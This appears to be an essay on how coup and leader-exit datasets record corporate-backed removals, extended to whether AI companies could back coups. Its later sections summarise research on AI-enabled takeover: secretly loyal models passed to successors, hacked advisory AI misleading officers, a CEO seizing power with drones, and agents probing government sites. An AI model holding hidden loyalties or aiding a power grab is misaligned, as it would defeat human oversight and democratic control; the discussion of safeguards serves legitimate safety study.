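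Brazil's president Getúlio Vargas is a useful comparison with Allende. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall 2019), a list from an American research group called the Center for Systemic Peace, records that he shot himself in August 1954, after investigators had linked him to an attempt to kill a newspaper editor. The list classifies his exit as a resignation forced by poor performance or loss of authority, though he never resigned. Under the written Archigos rule, his death would apparently count as natural. The exception that fits Allende applies less clearly to Vargas because no soldiers had entered his palace, but he too killed himself because he was about to lose power.

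*Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the guide to a newer dataset called Leader Survival Data, has separate codes for suicide, for "assassinated or forced suicide", which counts as irregular, and for leaders whom domestic actors depose. Allende could fit any of the three. The instructions repeat the Archigos rule and list his exit as irregular, so a coder can rule out plain suicide but must still choose between the other two.

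### Five removals in the data

Most other datasets in this field list coups rather than leaders. Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive. Foreigners may play only a supporting role. Marshall and Marshall require a forceful seizure of power by a faction of the country's ruling or political elite. They exclude cases in which invading foreign forces removed the government or gave crucial support to those who did. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois has a longer list, which contained 1,161 events in its February 2026 version and records what kind of actor initiated each coup, such as soldiers or rebels.

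The table shows how five removals fit the data on leader exits. "Named" means that the source uses the case as an example. "By rule" means that the source's published definition points to the classification shown, though the entry in the data could differ. "Unconfirmed" means that the dataset covers the period but the definition does not settle how the case is recorded.

| Removal | Archigos | Powell and Thyne | Marshall and Marshall | Cline Center | Leader Survival Data |
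|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal 1757 | Too early (starts 1875) | Too early (starts 1950) | Too early (starts 1946) | Too early (starts 1945) | Too early (starts 1789) |
| Honduras 1911 | Unconfirmed | Too early | Too early | Too early | Unconfirmed |
| Iran 1953 | Irregular exit (named) | Coup (named) | Coup (by elimination) | Unconfirmed | Irregular exit (named) |
| Guatemala 1954 | Irregular exit (by rule) | Unconfirmed | Coup (by elimination) | Unconfirmed | Irregular exit (by rule) |
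| Chile 1973 | Irregular exit (named) | Coup (by rule) | Coup (by elimination) | Unconfirmed | Irregular exit (named) |

All three Cold War cases are very probably on Marshall and Marshall's list of successful coups, but this is inferred by elimination. Marshall and Marshall are confident that the list is complete, and they print separate lists of forced changes of leader that they do not consider coups, including foreign invasions, rebel victories, assassinations and forced resignations. None of the three cases appears on those separate lists.

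The table omits two other datasets because their entries for these cases are unconfirmed. They are Colpus, a coup dataset by Chin, Carter and Wright, and a list of foreign-imposed regime changes by Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten. The list would be the more interesting addition because it is built around the intervening state and could well include removals that Archigos treats as domestic.

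The classification of Honduras is uncertain because Dávila left office through legal procedures while he was losing a war. Goemans and colleagues associate most irregular exits with the use or threat of force, which suggests that his exit was irregular, but he left under an agreement that both sides signed on an American warship, which is not typical of a coup.

The datasets agree on Iran and Chile, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if their authors hadn't borrowed from one another. Powell and Thyne began with 14 earlier sources, including an older version of the Marshalls' list. Marshall and Marshall then checked their list against Archigos and against Powell and Thyne's. The Cline Center drew on both coup lists and later added 47 events after examining Colpus. A mistake or an assumption in one dataset could easily have spread to the others.

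Some of the datasets also share a funder. Marshall and Marshall disclose that the Political Instability Task Force sponsored their research and that the CIA funds the task force. Goemans thanks the same task force for financial support for *Archigos*. The CIA has thus indirectly helped pay for data in which the coups it backed count as domestic events. But there is no sign that the money shaped the *Archigos* rule, which has a sound practical basis, and Goemans and his co-authors openly mention the suspected foreign role in both Chile and Iran.

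### Guatemala and the length of a coup

Guatemala is the hardest of the three Cold War cases to fit into the coup datasets, because several different people took power within two weeks. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, while Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month.

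Árbenz's first successor, Colonel Díaz, lasted about two days, and the first government to last seven days was the junta under Castillo Armas, who took it over on 8 July 1954. But Monzón was in every junta for the ten days from 28 June to 8 July. Whether the Guatemalan officers carried out a successful coup by the seven-day test therefore depends on whether Díaz or Monzón counts as their leader.

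Only Castillo Armas passes the one-month test, but he fits the rest of the definition poorly. He was an exile rather than a member of a faction within the ruling elite, and he depended on the CIA's aircraft. A strict reader could count the aircraft as crucial support from invading foreign forces and conclude that Guatemala was not a coup. The Marshalls did not include Guatemala in their list of foreign invasions, so they presumably considered the army's refusal to fight decisive.

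Powell and Thyne give equal weight to who carried out the removal. Árbenz's fall counts as a coup with foreign help if the officers removed him, but not if Castillo Armas's men did, because that would be an attack from outside the state. Powell and Thyne discarded 153 alleged coups from earlier datasets because they were insurgent fighting, and another 18 because foreign governments or mercenaries had carried them out.

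Archigos does not have this difficulty with the length of a coup, because it includes leaders who held power for less than a day. But including them can inflate a count of removals. Díaz soon lost office too, so a researcher who counts irregular exits may find two or more in Guatemala that summer, all resulting from one CIA operation.

### Iran and a company that belonged to a government

Mossadegh's fall in 1953 is the clearest example of how the datasets treat foreign backing, although the company's part in it is harder to isolate than in the other cases. Powell and Thyne judge that the coup was unlikely to have happened without the CIA's influence, but they include it because Iranians ultimately carried it out. Goemans and colleagues reach a compatible answer by a slightly different route. If the datasets had a code for companies, recording both British support and the Anglo-Iranian Oil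 Company's support might count the British government twice, because it owned most of the company. The sensible test would be whether the company's managers acted without government instructions. The best-known evidence that they did is still Kermit Roosevelt's allegation about the first coup plan. Iran probably belongs under "state", with a note about the company.

### Bengal, before the data begin

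The East India Company's removal of Siraj ud-Daula in 1757 is the strongest case of corporate backing, but it predates all of these datasets. Archigos begins 118 years later, in 1875.

An earlier start date might not bring the Bengal removals into Archigos, which covers only independent states, using a list by the political scientists Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward. The nawab of Bengal was independent in practice but not in name. A coder could reasonably include Siraj ud-Daula, but Mir Jafar would be harder to justify because he depended on the Company's troops. If a company becomes strong enough to choose a country's rulers, the country may no longer qualify as independent, and Archigos would then record the first removal in a series but omit the later ones.

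Leader Survival Data solves this second problem. Chatterton and colleagues include colonies, regions and chiefdoms as well as countries, so a ruler does not have to be independent to appear. Their residual category of territories mentions "trading outposts, companies, castles", so a company can be in the data as a place with its own leaders. The dataset is the post-1789 version of a larger project called Political Leaders through Time, so it does not cover 1757 either.

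A company can also appear as the body that put a leader in office. One code for how a leader came to power is appointment by "a foreign power or any non-domestic organization", with a trading company and a United Nations representation as examples. There is no matching code for how a leader left. The nearest is deposition by a foreign state, which does not cover companies.

If the data went back to 1757, Mir Jafar's entry could carry both the code for force and the code that covers trading companies, because coders can select more than one. Siraj ud-Daula's exit would probably be attributed to domestic actors, since Mir Jafar's side captured and killed him. The Company would then appear in the row for Mir Jafar's entry but not in the row for Siraj ud-Daula's exit, even though its soldiers had won the battle.

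Even the entry code is of limited use, because it groups trading companies with foreign governments and the United Nations, so nobody can count the companies without going back to the individual cases. In a second version of the question, coders must pick the single most important body, and the wording is only "appointed by a foreign power". With its later start, the period still includes some of the Company's conquests, such as its overthrow of Tipu Sultan of Mysore in 1799. He died in the fighting, but the code for such deaths, "died in battle in foreign war", does not show that one side was a company.

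### What a researcher loses

Goemans and colleagues recorded how leaders left office and what happened to them in the following year. About three-quarters of all leaders escaped punishment, but only about a fifth of those removed irregularly by domestic forces did. About 43% of the leaders who left irregularly went into exile. These outcomes matter for theories of war, because a leader who expects exile or prison may gamble on a conflict that a leader who expects a safe retirement would avoid.

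Nobody can do the same for company-backed removals, because the datasets offer no way to find them. The paper also found that leaders who came to power irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. Leaders whom companies helped into office do not seem to have been safer. The East India Company replaced Mir Jafar after three years, and one of Castillo Armas's guards assassinated him after three. Such leaders may have done worse than others who came in by force, perhaps because they owed so much to foreigners, but two cases are too few to tell.

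The gap also makes it harder to compare expropriations that led to coups with those that did not, a comparison that Dube and colleagues' sample did not allow. Archigos could identify the leaders who fell, but researchers currently have to collect the information on companies from other sources, one case at a time.

Failures are even harder to find. Kruger stayed in office after the Jameson Raid, so Archigos has no exit to record. Coup datasets do include failed attempts, but Powell and Thyne count only open attempts from within the state and leave out plots, so the CIA's cancelled 1952 plan for Guatemala would not qualify. Marshall and Marshall do list plots, though they trust this part of their data less. If a company field were added only to successful removals, every company in it would have succeeded, and readers could easily overestimate how often companies succeed.

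Perhaps the most serious loss is the distinction between quite different kinds of removal. If a foreign company paid for one rebellion without telling its government, and a foreign intelligence service paid for another, the finer Archigos codes would probably class both as removals by "domestic rebel forces with foreign support". Yet a government would need to watch companies' money to prevent the first kind and embassies to prevent the second.

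### The case for leaving companies out

Dataset coders had good reason to be cautious. Corporate backing has to be deliberate, so they would have to know what a company intended as well as what it did. Goemans and colleagues avoid a similar question about assassinations by counting them all as irregular exits, without judging the "real" intention behind any of them.

Different coders would also disagree, and because company-backed removals are rare, the disagreement would be easy to overlook. Suppose two people each read about the same 200 irregular exits. Each marks ten as company-backed, but they agree on only five of those. They have given the same answer in 190 cases out of 200, or 95%, which sounds excellent. Yet two people who each marked ten cases at random would agree about 90.5% of the time anyway. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

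*kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Many projects aim for at least 0.7. When the Cline Center revised its data for version 2.0.0, it deleted variables on which its coders had not agreed often enough. A field for company involvement could easily have been deleted for the same reason.

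Even open foreign support is hard to classify. Marshall and Marshall put the fall of the Taliban in 2001 under foreign invasions because American forces gave crucial support to Afghan rebels. They put the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 under rebel victories, although they describe the rebels as "backed by NATO warplanes". The number of foreign troops on the ground is one argument for treating the two cases differently. Secret corporate support, such as ITT's payments to El Mercurio's owners through a Swiss bank account, is harder to detect and so harder to classify.

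When companies helped in secret, what researchers find also depends on which archives are open. Suppose American companies and companies from elsewhere each backed one coup in ten. If documents revealed half of the American cases and a tenth of the others, the data would show rates of 5% and 1%. American companies would seem five times as likely to back a coup, only because the United States publishes more of its files. The record also changes over time. The State Department's 1983 volume on Guatemala left out the CIA, so a researcher who relied on it to code the coup would have missed the most important foreign participant.

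It can also be unclear who counts as "the company". Jameson invaded the Transvaal without Rhodes's permission, and in Bengal in 1763 members of the Company's council used its army largely for their own purposes. A single yes-or-no column would hide these differences, and coding Bengal as "yes" would blame the directors in London for something they later condemned.

These are strong objections to a column headed "Did a company cause this removal?" but weaker ones to recording companies at all. Goemans and colleagues record support from foreign governments in their finer codes, even though it is also secret, deliberate and unevenly documented. The main difference is that a government may one day release its secret files, as the CIA did with its files on Guatemala, while a company is usually free to destroy its own.

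### Recording acts and evidence

It would be more reliable to record what a company did and how good the evidence is, and to leave motive and effect to historians. Coders can check whether a company paid for a ship much more easily than they can agree on whether the ship brought down the president. For the same five removals, such a record might look like this.

| Removal | What the company or its owner did | Evidence |
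|---|---|---|
| Bengal 1757 | Fought with its own troops, after a signed agreement with the new ruler | The Company's records and the treaty |
| Honduras 1911 | Paid for a ship, weapons and a commander | Mostly popular biography |
| Iran 1953 | Allegedly proposed the first coup plan | One participant's claim |
| Guatemala 1954 | Gave the rebels money and lent a ship for the 1952 plan; its lobbyist asked the CIA to help them | CIA documents with names removed, and historians' accounts |
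| Chile 1973 | Paid the owners of a newspaper that worked for a coup | CIA records and a Senate inquiry |

Existing datasets already have most of the features needed to record a company's role. Chatterton and colleagues let coders choose several answers for how a leader came to power and mark in a separate column whether the answer is highly uncertain. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for every event and publishes a 365-page document that lists them. Two sources would not always be enough to establish a company's role, since popular books on Zemurray repeat one another's stories, but the list would let readers check the evidence.

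A blank in the column could mean that no company took part, or only that researchers found no evidence of one. A lack of evidence means more for a coup whose archives are open than for one whose archives are closed. The column should distinguish these cases so that users don't treat closed archives as proof that no company took part.

Some of this information could go into notes rather than codes. Marshall and Marshall treat the role of foreign governments this way, mentioning in passing that the United States supported a coup in Panama in 1941 and that South Africa backed one in Lesotho in 1986. Notes take little effort to write and don't require researchers to assign a doubtful case to a category, but researchers must code them before running statistical tests.

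A search for corporate-backed removals could begin with the almost 900 pages of Archigos case descriptions, or with the alleged coups that Powell and Thyne excluded. Any company-funded mercenary expedition after 1950 that an earlier dataset misclassified as a coup should be among the 18 events they excluded as the work of foreign governments or mercenaries.

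## Could AI companies do the same?

Nobody has shown that an AI company has ever backed the removal of a leader. People who fear that one might do so rely partly on history and partly on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. The argument from history has four premises:

1. A government threatens what the company values most.
2. The company has force of its own, or a state is willing to act for it.
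3. People inside the target country cooperate.
4. The company's managers expect to escape serious punishment.

According to this argument, if all four premises hold, an AI company could do what the East India Company did in Bengal or Zemurray did in Honduras. The earlier cases fit the premises only roughly. Jameson, for example, had no uprising in Johannesburg to join, and he failed. Even if the premises hold, the argument shows at most that a removal is possible, because a company with a grievance may prefer to negotiate or sue. How likely a removal is depends on whether the premises hold for AI companies, and the answer is different for a foreign government than for the company's own.

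### What a government can take from an AI company

The obsolescing bargain predicts trouble when a company has sunk money into something it cannot move. An AI company's nearest equivalent to a mine is a data centre, which holds specialised chips and uses a lot of electricity. A foreign government could tax it, seize it or cut off its power. But much of the value lies in the model, a file of numbers called weights, and the company can keep copies elsewhere. Allende's government could run ITT's telephones without ITT, but a government that seized a data centre without getting the weights would still need a model to run on the chips.

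A foreign government can also fine an AI company or ban its service. The company then loses at most one national market, which hurts its business but rarely destroys it. An AI company with customers worldwide has less reason to plot against a single host government than Anaconda did, because most of Anaconda's value was in Chile.

An AI company's own government is a much bigger threat to it. That government writes the laws the company operates under, and it can restrict exports of the company's products or break the company up. For the leading American developers, this is the US government, which used some of these powers in 2026.

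### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

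In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request from Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, to drop these limits. On 3 March he declared the company a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the designations. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It decided that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

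The courts disagreed about the government's motive, but they also applied different laws. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm.

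The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that people might die if Claude stopped working as instructed during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

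In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

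Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that draws on Al Jazeera and Reuters. The Pentagon therefore hurt the company without threatening its survival, and the company fought back with lawsuits and public argument, as companies usually do.

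### Who may use the newest models

In June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. According to Masnick (2026), who criticised the decision, officials acted because of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had reported to them.

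By the end of the month the administration was proposing to vet new models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry now missed the previous administration's approach to regulation. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. United Fruit faced an antitrust suit, but no official in Washington could have stopped its banana sales within a week.

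*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that in November the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules on advanced AI. They may be sincere, though tighter rules can also make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. This kind of spending does not count as backing a leader's removal.

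OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, also probed US government websites in the summer of 2026, according to the Associated Press. But the company responded by pausing training of its latest models, and nobody has shown that it intended the agents to probe the sites.

The first premise is therefore weak for foreign governments but fairly strong for the US government, which can seriously damage an American AI company and has shown that it is willing to do so.

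### Finding a state that is willing to act

An AI company could ask Washington to act against a foreign government, as United Fruit and ITT did. It might find Washington easier to persuade than they did. During the Cold War, corporate persuasion worked best on officials who already saw a security threat, and American officials already treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. But officials who think a technology is that important also want to control the companies that make it, so a company that asked for help could end up with more government supervision than it wanted.

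An AI company may already have supplied a tool for a removal. According to Adevărul, Al Jazeera reported that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, in January 2026. Even if this is right, it does not necessarily mean that Anthropic backed the removal. Backing has to be deliberate, and the report does not suggest that Anthropic proposed the operation or supplied Claude for it. Under Attorney General Harmon's 1895 test, selling the military a general-purpose product under an ordinary contract is commercial. It would be different if Anthropic had adapted the model for the operation, knowing its aim.

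It is much harder to imagine a company acting against its own government with current technology. The company would have no troops and no friendly home government to call on. The police could reach its offices, staff and many of its data centres, and the government could withhold the electricity, permits and chips it needs. In this case the second premise is false today, and those who think it could become true are making a forecast about AI.

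### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the most detailed version of that forecast. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. They consider AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading people. They accept that such systems would be far more advanced than those of 2025, but think they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

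Much of their case rests on the size of the potential AI workforce. They estimate that a single project could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030 if AI systems come to use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The efficiency assumption may well be wrong, but even a thousandth of the lower figure, five million workers, would be more than any company employs.

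The report describes three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce whose developers train it to follow one leader's instructions. Rulers and chief executives now depend on many people, some of whom will refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, but AI systems might not. In one of the report's examples, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. In another, an AI company's systems follow any legal instruction, and they might help to tamper with later models because tampering is not clearly illegal.

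The second risk factor is secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in AI systems to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive might replace most of the company's researchers with AI systems that obey him, and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors. If the armed forces later used those successors to design or control weapons, the executive could take command of the weapons without any officer's help. In 2025 researchers could already train models to hide their aims, but only crudely and in ways that were easy to detect.

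The third is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. The paper argues that rising costs will probably reduce the number of leading AI projects, and that whoever first automates AI research could pull far ahead. Inside a project, safety rules might keep the most dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff while top executives kept full access. Those executives could then use the AI to plan strategy, find weaknesses in military computers or design new weapons.

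One of the report's scenarios closely resembles the argument from history, because the takeover follows a government's threat to a company. In this scenario, an AI company automates its own research, then replaces its employees, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories run by robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones. The drones neutralise key military and government officials, and he declares himself acting head of state.

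The table shows whom the earlier companies relied on and what could replace them if the forecast is right.

| What companies needed | Earlier example | Possible replacement | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | The East India Company's sepoys | Drones and robots | Secret loyalties in the state's weapons, or exclusive access used to build new ones |
| Officers who change sides or stand aside | Mir Jafar in Bengal, the army in Guatemala | Military AI that obeys the plotters or does nothing | Secret loyalties, or exclusive access used for hacking |
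| Bankers | The Jagat Seths | The company's own AI revenue | Exclusive access |
| Agents and planners | William Watts, the CIA's officers | AI systems that do the same work | A workforce loyal to one leader |
| Publicists | Edward Bernays, El Mercurio | AI-written persuasion and false reports | Exclusive access |

Money would be the smallest obstacle for an AI company, as Anthropic's share sale shows. The difficult part would be replacing soldiers and officers, which would require either armed forces to hand over much of their fighting to machines or the company to build an army undetected.

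### Why a company would find it harder than a president

Davidson sees more obstacles for a company than for a head of state. On episode 46 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he said that an AI company would have exclusive access to its best models by default, whereas a president would have to demand it. But a president could openly push for loyal military systems by claiming that the armed forces should obey their commander-in-chief, while a company would have to hide what it was doing.

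A company would have to hide a model's secret loyalty for a long time, too, because a better test might reveal it five years later if somebody kept a copy of the weights. Davidson also doubts that an army will ever put one general-purpose model in charge of all its weapons. He expects hundreds of specialised systems, built by different contractors and checked by people who already worry about foreign spies. A company might not be able to keep a hidden loyalty intact through all of them.

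Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up". He suggested that two of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance. That gives 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if the second figure assumes the first step has already happened, and he treated this as roughly the same range. His estimate covers coups by presidents as well as by companies, so it is too high for companies alone. It is also one researcher's guess about technology that does not exist yet, and there is little history to check it against.

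### Help from inside

The third premise is that people in the target country cooperate. In the AXRP interview, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why plotters may need less cooperation than one would expect. Soldiers mostly do not want to fight each other, so they try to be on the winning side. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce that they have the army's support may get it, because each officer assumes that the others have already agreed. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the rest stays passive.

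Davidson applies the same reasoning to military AI. If 10% of a country's military systems obeyed the plotters and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotters could win. Forethought also describes how plotters could hack an AI system that advises officers and use it to tell all of them that the coup has broad support. The CIA's fake rebel radio station had a similar purpose in Guatemala in 1954, but an officer who doubted it could telephone a colleague. That check would be weaker if both officers consulted the same AI system.

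A foreign army would have to adopt the company's systems before a secret loyalty in them could matter. Many governments will be wary of putting an American company's AI in charge of their weapons, and the others could buy from several suppliers. An AI company working abroad would probably still need local allies, such as generals, politicians or newspaper owners, and AI would only help it find and persuade them.

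A company also needs its own staff to cooperate. Davidson pointed out that managers who told their employees about a coup and asked them to keep quiet would quickly fail. This protection would weaken if AI systems replaced the employees. A few employees might also act without their managers. Davidson thinks the people who handle the final stage of training, where a model acquires its particular character, are best placed to insert a secret loyalty. It would then be unclear, as it was with Jameson, whether the company had acted or only some of its people.

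### Expecting to get away with it

Earlier managers had good reason to expect light punishment. Parliament cleared Clive, no court tried Rhodes, and prosecutors never charged ITT's chairman. An AI company that helped Washington remove a foreign leader could probably expect the same, since the government would hardly prosecute a company for helping it.

A company that acted abroad against Washington's wishes would take a bigger risk than Zemurray did. The Pentagon has excluded a supplier over contract terms, and it would presumably respond more harshly to one that started a private war. The company would also leave better evidence than a gunrunner in 1911, because modern companies keep records of their code, training data and computer use.

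A company that acted against its own government would take an even greater risk. If the attempt failed, the company's managers would face trial in the country where they live, though there might be nobody left to punish the company if it succeeded.

Filan suggested another deterrent. A company that can build an AI system with hidden aims should worry that the system also has hidden aims of its own. Even if its managers were 95% sure of the system's loyalty, they would be giving up comfortable lives and accepting a 5% chance of helping an AI take over. Davidson was not convinced. He thought a company might have good tests that its AI could not cheat, and that it would already have accepted a similar risk by releasing the model. But he agreed that plotters would want to spread their AI through the armed forces faster than rivals could, and that managers worried about losing control would hesitate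 to do this.

### Comparisons with the East India Company

The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is probably the best-known book to compare AI companies with colonial powers. She argues that OpenAI and its rivals resemble empires because they take other people's data and creative work, depend on badly paid workers in poorer countries, and justify this as a mission to benefit everyone. She does not accuse them of the violence of the old empires. Her comparison is mainly about how the companies get their resources, so it could be right even if none of them could overthrow a government.

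The East India Company is a poor guide to whether today's AI companies could remove a national leader. AI companies have no charter to wage war, hold no territory, and can communicate with their government without months of delay.

The Company's rise still shows the risk of judging a company by its current strength. The small garrison that lost Calcutta in 1756 was a poor guide to the army the Company would later build. But the Company could already send reinforcements from Madras and had the legal right to raise more troops, whereas AI companies have nothing similar.

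The comparison works better for how a state can come to depend on a company. By 1773 Britain relied on the Company for its income from India. Forethought raises the similar concern that a government getting most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much like some oil-rich governments now.

Governments also depend on AI companies for services. Claude was running in classified American military systems before the dispute began, and after Hegseth's decision the Pentagon gave itself almost seven months, until 30 September, to end all work that involved Anthropic. This suggests that Claude was hard to replace quickly, but also that the Pentagon was confident it could be replaced. Later models may be harder to replace if one company gets far ahead.

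Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, thinks a company might gain power without removing anyone. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she described a future United States that still holds elections, but where parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have no work and vote for whoever offers the best benefits, while a small group of business owners decides foreign policy and investment. The nawab of Bengal was also a figurehead after 1765, but the Company had overthrown rulers by force to reach that point. Hadshar's scenario requires no overthrow, so it would not count as a removal, though it would be a serious loss of democratic control.

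### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and make sure that no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. It says governments should closely supervise any company that uses AI to develop weapons, including factories that could quickly switch to making them.

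The second kind is technical. Independent auditors would examine a model, its training data and its code for secret loyalties. Several people would review every change to the code, and different teams would control different stages of training. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights so that anyone could later check whether they had changed. These measures have to work against senior executives as well as outsiders, which makes them awkward for the executives who would have to approve them.

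The third is to spread information and capabilities among more people. AI projects would tell legislators, officials and auditors what their most advanced internal models can do, and share many of those capabilities with them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson said that having even two separate developers would help a lot. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could have one company's system control a robot and the other's able to switch it off.

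### Objections to the safeguards

A leader who wants to seize power could remove many of these protections first. Forethought accepts this but expects some to last, partly because a government cannot change the terms of a contract on its own. The Anthropic case has weakened that argument. The Pentagon did not have to change Anthropic's terms, because it could stop using Anthropic and tell its contractors to do the same. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use this power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic's request for a rehearing similarly argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

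The Pentagon's argument also deserves some weight. A supplier whose product can stop working in the middle of a lawful operation has power over the armed forces, whatever its motives. The court noted that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. A government worried about secret loyalties would raise the same points, and the law that the US government used against Anthropic could also help it exclude a company that really was plotting against it.

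Hadshar told Qureshi that audits might prevent corporate coups but also make companies less able to resist an abusive government. A well-meaning company might want a hidden way to disable its systems if a president turned them against the public, and a good audit would find it. Officials who supervise AI companies could also misuse their access. Other critics fear that leaders who take the danger seriously will put their own allies in charge of the AI companies. Safeguards that strengthen only the government or only the companies may therefore just change who can stage a coup.

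Training AI to obey the law also has problems. Filan pointed out that the law is often unclear and that some valuable political changes, including American independence, began illegally. If California declared independence and most Americans supported it, an automated army would need instructions on how to respond. Davidson conceded that even careful rules might fix too much in place. He suggested that AI systems could try to predict how judges acting in good faith would decide, but this would leave a lot to the AI's judgement during a crisis.

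So far governments have adopted only a small part of this programme. On 3 December 2026 the White House met the six signatories of its voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. They also promised controls to keep their models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the published commitments mentions models that are secretly loyal to the companies' leaders.

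## How an AI company's part in a removal would be recorded

If an AI company helped to remove a leader, political scientists would have to record the event with categories designed for soldiers, rebels and foreign states. This section uses five invented cases, which are not forecasts, to show what the published rules of Archigos and the Cline Center's coup dataset imply.

Archigos classifies an exit by who directly removed the leader, while the Cline data record which types of actor initiated a coup, with several types possible for one event. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a coup as an "organized effort" to remove a national government's executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace the authority at the top of any branch of government. The plotters do not have to belong to the state. In *List of coups and coup attempts*, Wikipedia user SamuelRiv copied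 the definitions of the actor types, and the data up to 2019, into an unfinished draft that may contain errors.

| Invented case | Likely Archigos code | Likely Cline Center types |
|---|---|---|
| A company persuades its home government to topple a foreign leader covertly | Irregular exit, domestic military with foreign support | Military, foreign-backed |
| A company supplies officers who stage a coup abroad | Irregular exit, domestic military, with foreign support if a company counts | Military |
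| A company's head removes his own country's leader through secretly loyal military systems | Irregular exit, other means | Dissident, a partial fit |
| AI agents bring down a government without the company's authorisation | Depends on how the leader leaves | Possibly not a coup |
| The leader stays in office while the company makes the decisions | Probably no exit | A coup only if the change was sudden and irregular |

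### Persuading the home government

Suppose an AI company warns its home government that a foreign president is about to hand the company's technology to a rival power. The government secretly pays officers in the president's country, who depose him. Archigos coders would record an irregular exit because domestic soldiers removed him. They would use the code for military actors with foreign support if they knew about the payments, and the code for military actors without foreign support if they didn't.

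Coders at the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* who knew about the payments would probably mark the coup as both military and foreign-backed. But the project records only whether foreign governments took part, not which ones. The centre clarified this after Spanish-language media wrongly reported that it had documented more than 300 cases of American involvement in coups.

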